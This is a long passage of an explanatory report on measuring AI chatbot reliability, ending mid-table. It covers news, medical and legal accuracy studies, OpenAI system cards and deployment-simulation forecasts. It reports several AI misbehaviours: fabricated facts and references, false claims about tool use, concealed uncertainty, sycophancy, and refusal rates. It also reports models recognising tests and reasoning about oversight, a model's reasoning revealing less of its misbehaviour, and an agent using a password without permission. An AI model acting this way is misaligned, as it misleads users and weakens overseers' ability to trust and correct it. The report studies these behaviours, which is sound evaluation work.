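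A failure rate that combines several criteria can be much higher than the rate of inaccurate answers. In the EBU study, 20% of answers had a significant accuracy problem, but 45% had a significant problem of some kind. The gap was wider in a May 2026 test of four chatbots by the start-up Forum AI. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but just under 36% contained a factual error. Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers, which allowed it to ask more than 3,100 questions but means its figures also depend on how reliable that model is.

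The EBU's 45% figure also depends on which questions the broadcasters chose. A significant problem other than sourcing appeared in 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The test differed from ordinary use in two ways. Each prompt began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their websites lifted the blocks during the test. The request for particular sources may have caused some errors. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the ways assistants fail, gives an example. When Georgia's public broadcaster asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the site,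 he had not. It should have answered that the site didn't cover the question. Few users restrict their questions to one broadcaster, so this error may be rarer in everyday use.

The study has less evidence on uncertainty than on sourcing because its grading form had no question about uncertainty. Its discussion of over-confidence relies on the journalists' comments and on striking examples. Gemini, for instance, wrote that NASA astronauts had not been stuck in space and that users might be thinking of a film, although two astronauts had spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days. Copilot called Francis the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. These examples can't be used to estimate how often answers lacked a hedge they needed.

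The journalists knew the subject and could check their own organisation's reporting, but they also worked for publishers with a stake in how AI companies use that reporting. Project teams rechecked every problem that a journalist had rated as significant, which would remove false alarms but was less likely to find problems the journalist had missed. *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, a study covering 15 countries, used one group of experts to write a reference text on each topic and another group to grade the chatbots. This makes graders less likely to mark an answer down just because it differs from what they would have written.

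In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 in an earlier round, collected in December 2024, to 37% of 237. The assistants probably improved, especially since the first round used paid versions of three of them and the second used free ones. But some of the drop may come from easier questions, because the second round's organisers had to choose questions further in advance and so probably included fewer developing stories, which are difficult for assistants.

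### How rarely chatbots decline

The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the EBU study, including extra ones on local subjects. That is about 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. The EBU also cites the monitoring company NewsGuard, which found that chatbots' non-response rate on news topics fell from 31% in August 2024 to 0% a year later, after they gained web search.

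Refusals were just as rare in a medical study published in BMJ Open in April 2026. In February 2025, researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each, ten apiece on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, two experts in each subject judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, meaning that someone who followed them without professional guidance could plausibly receive ineffective treatment or come to harm. The chatbots twice declined to answer. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* adds that the answers were consistently confident, with few caveats, and that no chatbot gave a fully accurate reference list.

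A low refusal rate is not in itself a failure, because most of the EBU's questions had answers and declining them would have been unhelpful. A refusal also would not have been the best reply to every doubtful question. LBC's *AI chatbots often ‘hallucinate’ and give inaccurate medical information, study says* quotes one of the medical questions, which asked which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy for treating cancer. A good reply corrects the premise, but a count of refusals would not include such a reply.

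Such a count can also include refusals unrelated to missing knowledge. Both refusals in the medical study came from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments, which suggests that a company rule caused them. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* collected 300 answers from three chatbots before the British election of July 2024 and found that Gemini often declined to answer. Google was restricting Gemini's answers about elections at the time. A later fall in refusals could equally mean that a company had relaxed such a rule.

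The 50% in the medical study is also a poor estimate of what patients usually receive, because the researchers designed the prompts to push chatbots towards misinformation. They acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. Open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list, led to 40 of the 49 answers that the graders called highly problematic, so a health service whose patients mostly ask yes-or-no questions might see far fewer bad answers.

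Second-hand reports of such studies also need careful reading. BMJ Group describes 58% of Grok's answers as "highly" problematic, while LBC reports that 58% were problematic to any degree, compared with 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. LBC's version is almost certainly right, because these figures fit the overall average of about 50%.

### Legal tools that promise grounded answers

Some companies sell legal research assistants that answer from a trusted collection of documents. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of them in *Hallucination-Free?*, whose title refers to providers' claims about such tools. They wrote 202 legal questions, put them to each tool in spring 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, and counted refusals and answers without proper support as incomplete.

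Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. Access to case law evidently reduced hallucinations but didn't eliminate them.

The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, as Lexis+ AI did, but it was much less useful and its complete answers were less reliable. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, so about one in five of its complete answers was a hallucination. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to more than 60% of the questions, which leaves only about a fifth answered accurately, so nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinations.

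Some of the questions contained a false premise. One asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States, when she had joined the majority. Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise and added more false information. A database of real decisions doesn't prevent this error unless the tool checks the question against those decisions.

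The choice of product also caused a dispute. The first version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's tool, because Thomson Reuters, which owns both, had not given the researchers access to Westlaw's. The company objected that they had tested the wrong product for general legal research, and then gave them access to Westlaw's tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. Even if a company is right that testers used the wrong product, the right one may not do better.

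### The developer interface and the consumer product

Testers often query models through a developer interface (API) because a program can then send thousands of questions and save the answers. Companies can object that answers from the API don't represent their consumer products. OpenAI and Google raised this objection to a trial that Full Fact (2026) described in August, in which several models gave misinformation when asked about fake images and false claims circulating online. Full Fact counted 39 major errors in five months.

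A test of voting advice before the US midterm elections led to a similar dispute. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) that testers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had asked seven chatbots about voting. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web.

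Repeating the test on the website is the right response to Anthropic's objection, but how much it settles depends on the number of questions. If testers asked 30 questions on the website and found 10 wrong answers, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 51%. That result would match an error rate of one in three but still leave room for a large effect from the safeguards. Wang, Baumann and colleagues found an average gap of 3.4 points between the two routes, which is small next to an error rate of one in three, but they used general test questions. A safeguard made for elections, such as a notice that sends voters to an official website, could matter much more for questions about voting.

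Two consumer products from the same company can give different answers. *Can you trust AI?*, a test by the British consumer organisation Which?, found that Google's AI Overviews and its Gemini chatbot behaved differently, although many people would expect the same results from both. Any error rate given for "Google's AI" therefore needs to be tied to a named product.

The objection applies differently to the shop, which probably uses its model through the developer interface. A test of this interface may be closer to the shop's setting than a test of the public website, whose safeguards the shop wouldn't automatically get. But an interface test would still leave out the shop's instructions and policy pages. A company's reply that its website is safer is a warning to businesses that build on the interface, because they may have to add the missing safeguards themselves.

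### Small samples and old versions

The four main studies differ considerably in how old their answers were by the time readers saw them.

| Study | Answers collected | Published | Questions and products | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact | July to September 2026 | October 2026 | 22 questions, 5 products, daily | fact-checkers |
| EBU | May and June 2025 | October 2025 | 30 questions, 4 products, 14 languages | 271 journalists |
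| BMJ Open | February 2025 | April 2026 | 50 questions, 5 products | two experts per subject |
| Magesh and colleagues | spring 2024 | 2025 | 202 questions, 3 legal tools and GPT-4 | the researchers |

By the time the EBU published its results, ChatGPT's default model had changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5. For Copilot and Perplexity, the researchers could record only that they had used the default, because the free versions didn't let users choose a model. Nobody can rerun a test on exactly the same system without knowing its version. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, more than a year after the broadcasters had collected the answers, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

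Many newer tests are very small. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, published in November 2026, tested four chatbots with 11 questions about a wrist injury. Graders found inaccurate or misleading statements in four answers from Copilot, four from Gemini 3.5 Flash and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. None of the 44 answers contained potentially harmful advice.

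These results are only weak evidence that ChatGPT and Perplexity are more reliable. Copilot and ChatGPT differed on only four questions, and if the two were equally reliable, all four differences would still favour the same chatbot one time in eight. ChatGPT made no errors in 11 answers, but its true error rate on similar questions could be as high as 24%. The overall error rate of 18% also doesn't show that medical answers have improved since the BMJ Open study, which found problems in half the answers it tested, because the wrist questions weren't designed to provoke misinformation and the graders applied different criteria.

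Newer models still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* (August 2026) reports that ChatGPT fabricated 18.2% to 50.0% of its references and DeepSeek 10.0% to 58.3%. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which limits how many it can invent but leaves readers of those answers with no specific sources to check.

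The kinds of failure seem to persist longer than the failure rates do. In May 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all named Francis as pope after his death. In September 2026, DeepSeek named Starmer as prime minister after he had left office. These examples involve different products and are more than a year apart, so they can't show whether outdated answers have become rarer. But they give a shop good reason to test what its assistant says in the days after a policy changes.

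Failures can also differ between languages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* audited six commercial chatbots with questions based on six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, and the chatbots did worse on questions in Hindi. An English-language test could miss errors a chatbot makes when it relies on foreign reports to answer a question about local news.

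### Invented cases in court filings

Errors are also discovered when they cause trouble. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers in New York filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has since collected hundreds of court decisions about similar filings in his *AI Hallucination Cases* database.

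Such a collection shows that invented citations get past users and reach judges, even though professional rules require lawyers to check their sources. It can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. If courts identified 100 such filings in a month, the rate would be 1% if lawyers had used AI for 10,000 filings and 0.01% for a million. The number of reported cases can also rise while the models improve, because more lawyers use AI or judges check more carefully. Many court decisions don't record the model's version or whether it could search a legal database.

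The collection also over-represents errors that are easy to detect. A judge can discover an invented case by looking it up, but someone has to read the judgment to notice that an assistant has cited a real case for something the court never decided. Magesh and colleagues found such miscitations in tools with access to real case law, so lawyers could cite fewer invented cases while citing more real ones wrongly without anyone noticing.

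The shop's complaints file will have a similar bias. If the assistant wrongly promises a customer a refund, the customer will complain when the shop refuses to pay. But if it wrongly says that opened headphones can't be returned, the customer may keep them, and the shop will never hear about the error.

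## Measurements on real conversations before and after release

The shop's chat logs contain all the questions and replies, unlike its complaints file. Chatbot companies have similar logs on a far larger scale. They can grade a sample to measure how a released model behaves, or replay old conversations with a new model to forecast how it will behave after release. Outsiders can't see these conversations, so nearly all the published figures come from the companies. OpenAI's are the most detailed.

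### Error rates for GPT-5

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document describing how they tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a test on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The models answered with web browsing on, and a grading model, which could also search the web, looked for major and minor factual errors. OpenAI reports these results:

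| | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

An average response from gpt-5-thinking contained about 7.5 claims, so an error rate of 4.5% means roughly one wrong claim for every three responses. The last column helps show whether a model lowered its error rate by saying less. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main made about 38% fewer wrong claims per response but also 13% fewer correct ones. The figures don't show whether gpt-5-main abstained more often or wrote shorter answers.

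With browsing on in both cases, gpt-5-thinking looks much more accurate on public benchmarks than on ChatGPT prompts. OpenAI reports error rates of 0.7% and 0.8% on the two parts of LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about concepts and objects, and 1.0% on FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people. The rate on ChatGPT prompts was 4.5 to 6.4 times as high. Without browsing, the model got 40% of SimpleQA questions wrong, though the other rates are percentages of claims rather than whole questions.

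Much of the gap between the benchmarks and the ChatGPT prompts probably comes from the benchmarks' subjects, because pages about well-known people and concepts are easy to find. Some of it may also come from the grading. OpenAI describes a different procedure for the benchmarks, in which o3 listed the claims in each response, checked them in batches of ten and could mark a claim as "unsure". The improvement over o3 was also larger on the benchmarks, where gpt-5-thinking made over 80% fewer errors, compared with 65% fewer on ChatGPT prompts.

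People who checked claims extracted by the production grader agreed with its judgments 75% of the time. OpenAI found that, where they disagreed, the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Even so, a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with the 4.5% error rate reported for gpt-5-thinking. Because the same grader judged both models, the figures support the conclusion that gpt-5-thinking makes fewer errors than o3 more strongly than they support 4.5% as its true error rate.

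### Training on the test's kind of problem

OpenAI also looked for deception, meaning replies that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions, such as claiming to have searched when the search tool was broken. It used a monitor to check the models' reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of real use. The table compares the monitor's results with those of four prepared tests, the last of which is AbstentionBench.

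| Failure rate | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Representative conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 56% |
| Failure to abstain on AbstentionBench | 56% | 47% | 16% |

OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking to admit failure when it couldn't complete a coding task, when its tools didn't work, and when important content had been removed from a request. The three tests with the largest improvements closely resemble that training. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, whose questions are unanswerable for many other reasons. A buyer who saw only the missing-image result would greatly overestimate how well the new model does elsewhere.

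One kind of deception, in which the model deliberately left out citations that its instructions required, became more common in the representative conversations. In many of these cases it had no relevant source to cite, so leaving out the citation may have been the better choice. Training the model to omit fewer citations could lead to more irrelevant links.

### What later system cards measure

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, measures factual errors only on conversations that users had flagged as containing them. It counts how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for versions released in August, adds a set of prompts that depend heavily on facts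 and a set of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Sol's error rate was about 60% lower than that of GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses only flagged conversations and reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI states in all three cards that these prompts are unusually hard and don't give error rates for ordinary use. The prompts can also make a new model look more accurate than the old one when it isn't. If each model gets 10% of questions wrong, independently of the other, the new model will be wrong on only 10% of the questions the old one got wrong. This bias affects the comparisons above to the extent that the flagged errors came from the older model in each pair. Flagged conversations also leave out errors that users didn't notice, where a hedge or a citation could have helped most.

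A model's reported error rate can change from one system card to the next, even when it is measured on prompts designed to mirror real conversations. According to Aigazine, a news site, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 reported that about 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims on such prompts were wrong, down from 4.5% in an earlier card. But the share of its responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. An improved model would normally do better on both measures, so the prompts or the grading probably changed.

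Anthropic's tests overlap more with the abstention benchmarks. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists tests of hallucination, resistance to false premises and whether the model gives in to pressure. These tests can show that one Claude model handles false premises better than another, but not how often users' questions contain them.

Companies can also compare a prepared test with a live experiment. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, gpt-5-main scored 64% lower than GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, OpenAI measured a drop of 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones, so the test had predicted the improvement fairly well. Test and live results agreed less well for the August models. Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on a self-harm test with simulated users, but OpenAI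 saw no increase in undesirable replies in live experiments. Neither comparison involved abstention, so a company would have to make one for abstention before relying on a prepared test of it.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), describe how OpenAI uses past conversations to forecast a new model's behaviour. Deployment simulation has five steps:

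1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. Fix the instructions for a judge model, and use it to measure how common each kind of misbehaviour is. These rates are the forecast.
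5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The shop could do the same with last month's chats. If a customer asked about opened headphones after two messages about delivery, the new model would get all three messages and the old assistant's replies to the first two. But the conversation ends with the new model's reply, so the test can't show how the customer would have responded. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from longer simulations.

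The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, checked them for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful or disallowed content, such as extremism, and most of the others concern honesty.

The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes came from conversations held one to three weeks after release. The team therefore couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to fit the results, but the new forecasts came too late to inform the release.

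### Forecasts for concealed uncertainty and fabricated facts

The table gives the five categories closest to abstention, hedging and sourcing, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 244.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| False claims about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
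| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 17.6 | 45.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

Concealed uncertainty means presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete. The simulation forecast that its rate would rise 39% from GPT-5.2's, but it rose only 1%. The simulation also forecast that the rate of fabricated facts would fall to less than half of GPT-5.2's, but it rose 20%. A forecast of no change would have been closer on both measures.

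The simulation did much better on false claims about tools, such as invented search results. These claims became three times as common. It also correctly forecast a large drop in needless requests for confirmation or clarification, such as asking for the shop's name when the customer has already given it. Of the 20 categories, this one is the closest to abstaining too often.

The method's largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a search of simulated conversations would have found it before that release. The method can therefore reveal a new kind of failure without accurately estimating how common it will be.

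The simulation beat the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in 8 of these. Looking only at these categories favors the simulation, because assuming no change is certain to be badly wrong in them, and nobody knows before a release which ones they will be. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates, on a logarithmic scale. But a forecast of no change would probably have correlated strongly too, because the observed rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000.

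The registered data mistakenly gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better. Using the wrong figure, a prediction of no change would have been off by a factor of more than four, compared with 2.5 for the simulation. Correcting the figure reduced the error of the no-change prediction to a factor of 1.2. The researchers disclosed and corrected the mistake, although this weakened their main result.

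In the study's best-known result, simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual hard prompts. This result covers only disallowed content, because the hard prompts don't test the honesty categories, so it doesn't show whether simulation can predict changes in concealed uncertainty. It is also based on 13 large changes across three releases. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model scored zero on the hard prompts, so they couldn't indicate a direction.

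### Why these rates are so low

The observed rate of fabricated facts is about 0.3% of replies, while 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses contained a major factual error. The two measurements used different models, judges and definitions. A reply counts as a fabrication only if the model presents information as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. If the shop's assistant states a thirty-day rule that doesn't exist, but nothing in its reasoning indicates that the rule is false, the reply counts as an error and not as a fabrication.

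Concealed uncertainty has the same limitation. The judge looks for uncertainty that the model had but didn't express, so it can miss a model that is confidently wrong. Calibration tests can catch this. A model could also score better on concealed uncertainty alone by being uncertain less often, even where uncertainty is justified.

### Errors from the simulation and from changing conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because people start asking different things. Williams and colleagues separate the two causes by replaying the new model's own conversations after its release. Suppose the shop replays its June chats with a new model and forecasts 30 cases of concealed uncertainty per 10,000 replies. It launches the model in July and finds 90 per 10,000 in the logs. When it replays the July chats with the same model, it gets 60. The change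 in conversations explains the rise from 30 to 60, a factor of 2, and the imperfect simulation explains the gap between 60 and 90, a factor of 1.5.

The two errors can also cancel out, making a forecast accurate by luck. If the July replay had given 180, the new conversations would have multiplied the rate by six, and the simulation would have given twice the true figure.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies through different software than the real product, a mismatch they have since fixed. Web search is harder to reproduce because a page may have changed since the user asked. If the shop replays a June question in August, the assistant may read a returns policy that didn't exist in June.

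Conversations also change while a model is in use. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed the models' instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. So a rate measured over two weeks in March may be a poor estimate for December, even if the company never replaces the model.

OpenAI compared simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 instead of comparing a simulation with real traffic, so an error that affects both models equally cancels out. It forecast 10% less concealed uncertainty with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, but more fabricated facts. OpenAI considers the fabricated facts a low risk because they are rare and the judge for that category is less precise. The 10% decrease passed a lenient significance test, at the 0.1 level and with no correction for testing many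 categories, so about one in ten categories with no real change would appear to have one.

OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation so much. If the method keeps changing between forecast and outcome, there will still be little evidence of how accurate its forecasts are.

### Does recognising a test change abstention?

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable various tests are by having a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read complete exchanges involving GPT-5.2 and classify each as a test or real use. A monitor also checked whether the model had reasoned about oversight, such as how someone would grade its answer.

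| | Classified as a test | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| AIME (school maths competition) | 99.93% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions and answers) | 98.89% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (coding by agents) | 99.51% | 16.91% |
| Tests of cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |

The detector flagged 98.9% to 100% of the runs in every group of traditional tests as tests, relying largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It flagged simulated conversations about as often as real ones, which is a clear advantage of simulation. Some of the real conversations it wrongly flagged came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

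These results don't show that recognising a test changes how often a model abstains. Only the detector was told to look for signs of a test. On the two question-and-answer sets, which most resemble an abstention benchmark, the detector nearly always recognised the test, but the model answering the questions reasoned about oversight in only about 1% of cases. That model might still have recognised the test without mentioning it.

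Recognising a test could plausibly change how often a model abstains, because GPT-5-mini guessed far more often when Kalai and colleagues told it that only correct answers would count. A model that recognises an exam question might respond as if a similar rule applied and guess more often. It might also treat the question as a test of honesty and abstain more often, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

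The closest check on actual behaviour is OpenAI's replay of 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with agents running GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags when OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had shown awareness of being tested, so awareness expressed in the models' reasoning doesn't explain the difference.

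This check covers actions such as using a password without permission. Minor flags, some for concealed uncertainty, also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, but OpenAI gives no separate figure for the tasks without signs of awareness. A tester could measure the effect on abstention by asking a model the same unanswerable questions as exam items and as ordinary customers' messages, then comparing how often it abstains, but none of these studies does this.

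The problem of models recognising tests may grow as they improve. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier Anthropic models did. OpenAI describes tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly because of this awareness, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model.

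Simulating an agent convincingly is also harder than simulating a chat, because the agent acts on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another model invent the tools' responses. A judge comparing a simulated run with the real one picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model had a copy of the original files, the record of the original run and other aids, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell them apart. For the Astra simulation it was 42.6%, which suggests some signs of a test remained.

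### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to release their anonymised chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting rates differed from those in real use by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they replayed recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat replays correctly showed which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

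Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models. WildChat did worst on six categories that they associate with agents, including concealed uncertainty and fabricated facts. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. The average factor of 2.44 is therefore too optimistic for estimates of how often a model conceals uncertainty.

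The old conversations clearly differ from current ones. About two-thirds of those in the sample contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. The old conversations also include little searching or tool use, where a newer model can misreport what it found.

Outside testers are at a further disadvantage because companies generally don't release a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the judge, the average error across the honesty categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, more than in any other category. This makes sense, because a judge who can't see the model's doubt can't easily tell that the answer left it out. Outside testers would do better to grade answers against known facts, or to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree.

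WildChat lets researchers compare companies' models on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models by four developers to 10,000 prompts and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag misaligned behaviour. They acknowledge that an OpenAI model may favour other OpenAI models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. Judges from other developers would test for it better.

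### Whose conversations, and who grades them

The ChatGPT samples leave out a large part of real use. Williams and colleagues included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and everything sent through the API. The observed rates therefore don't cover help desks built on the API or lawyers' questions about uploaded contracts. The excluded users may ask harder questions or suffer more from a mistake.

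In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the same judge graded the forecasts and the outcomes, so a consistent mistake would affect both. If the judge missed half of all concealed uncertainty, a forecast could match the observed rate exactly while the true rate was twice as high. The forecasts' median error factor of 1.5 measures how well they predict the judge's later verdicts, and doesn't account for errors in those verdicts.

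Changes in how models reason could make the judge less reliable. OpenAI says that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than that of earlier models, and that the model has more control over what it writes there. If the judge detects less concealed uncertainty in future, the model may be stating its doubts more often in its answers, or it may have stopped writing them down anywhere. Human graders could help show which has happened by comparing the answers with reliable sources.

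OpenAI also chooses the categories, writes the judge's instructions and decides which results to publish. None of the 20 categories measures how often the model abstains when it should, or whether its citations support its claims. In the study's favour, the researchers registered their hypotheses publicly and reported that the main one had failed. Outsiders can compare the published forecasts with the registered ones, but they can't check whether the judge was right about the roughly 1,700 flagged replies used to calculate the observed rate of concealed uncertainty, because the conversations are private.

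## Building an evaluation for one deployment setting

An organisation launching its first assistant has no logs to replay, and it can't work out its own error rate from a company's figures for ChatGPT, so it needs a test built around its own users, documents and costs. Suppose a public agency wants an assistant on its website to advise people about benefits. The assistant answers from official documents, cites them and can pass a question to a human adviser. The agency expects 20,000 questions a month. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

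### The decision and what to measure

The agency has to decide which questions the assistant should answer from April and which it should pass to an adviser, because "Is the assistant accurate?" is too vague to design a test around. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of government AI institutes, recommends that evaluators settle why they are testing, then define what they want to measure, and only then choose a benchmark. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, also builds each assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The agency can't rely on the international guide alone, because it covers ready-made tests of capability and leaves out tests of propensity, meaning how likely a system is to behave in a certain way. Whether an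 assistant abstains depends at least partly on propensity.

A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence about what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half came with evidence of their validity, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reviewers of the same papers agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

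The agency wants an assistant that "knows its limits", but nobody can grade that without a more precise definition. A usable one is that the assistant passes a question on when the official documents and the user's messages don't contain enough to settle it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two checks on a measure of an ability. Scores for the same ability should agree with one another, and they should agree less with scores for other abilities. If the agency's abstention score hardly matches advisers' views of when the assistant should have passed a question on, but closely follows the length of its replies, it is mostly measuring length.

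Teams should also set the pass mark before seeing the results. *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, explains that people change the standard once they have seen the scores. IMDA does allow later changes with a proper justification, such as a new safeguard. A team under pressure to launch can usually find a justification, so the agency deploying the assistant lists in advance the safeguards that would justify a change. Its pass mark is that the assistant may answer a type of question only if this helps users more than passing all such questions to advisers.

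### Pricing a wrong answer

To apply that rule, the agency needs an error penalty for each type of question. It asks a panel of claimants, welfare advisers and caseworkers how many people would have to get a right answer immediately, instead of waiting a day for an adviser, to make up for one person getting a wrong answer. That number is the penalty L, and the confidence threshold is t = L/(1 + L).

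| Type of question | Likely harm from a wrong answer | L | t |
|---|---|---|---|
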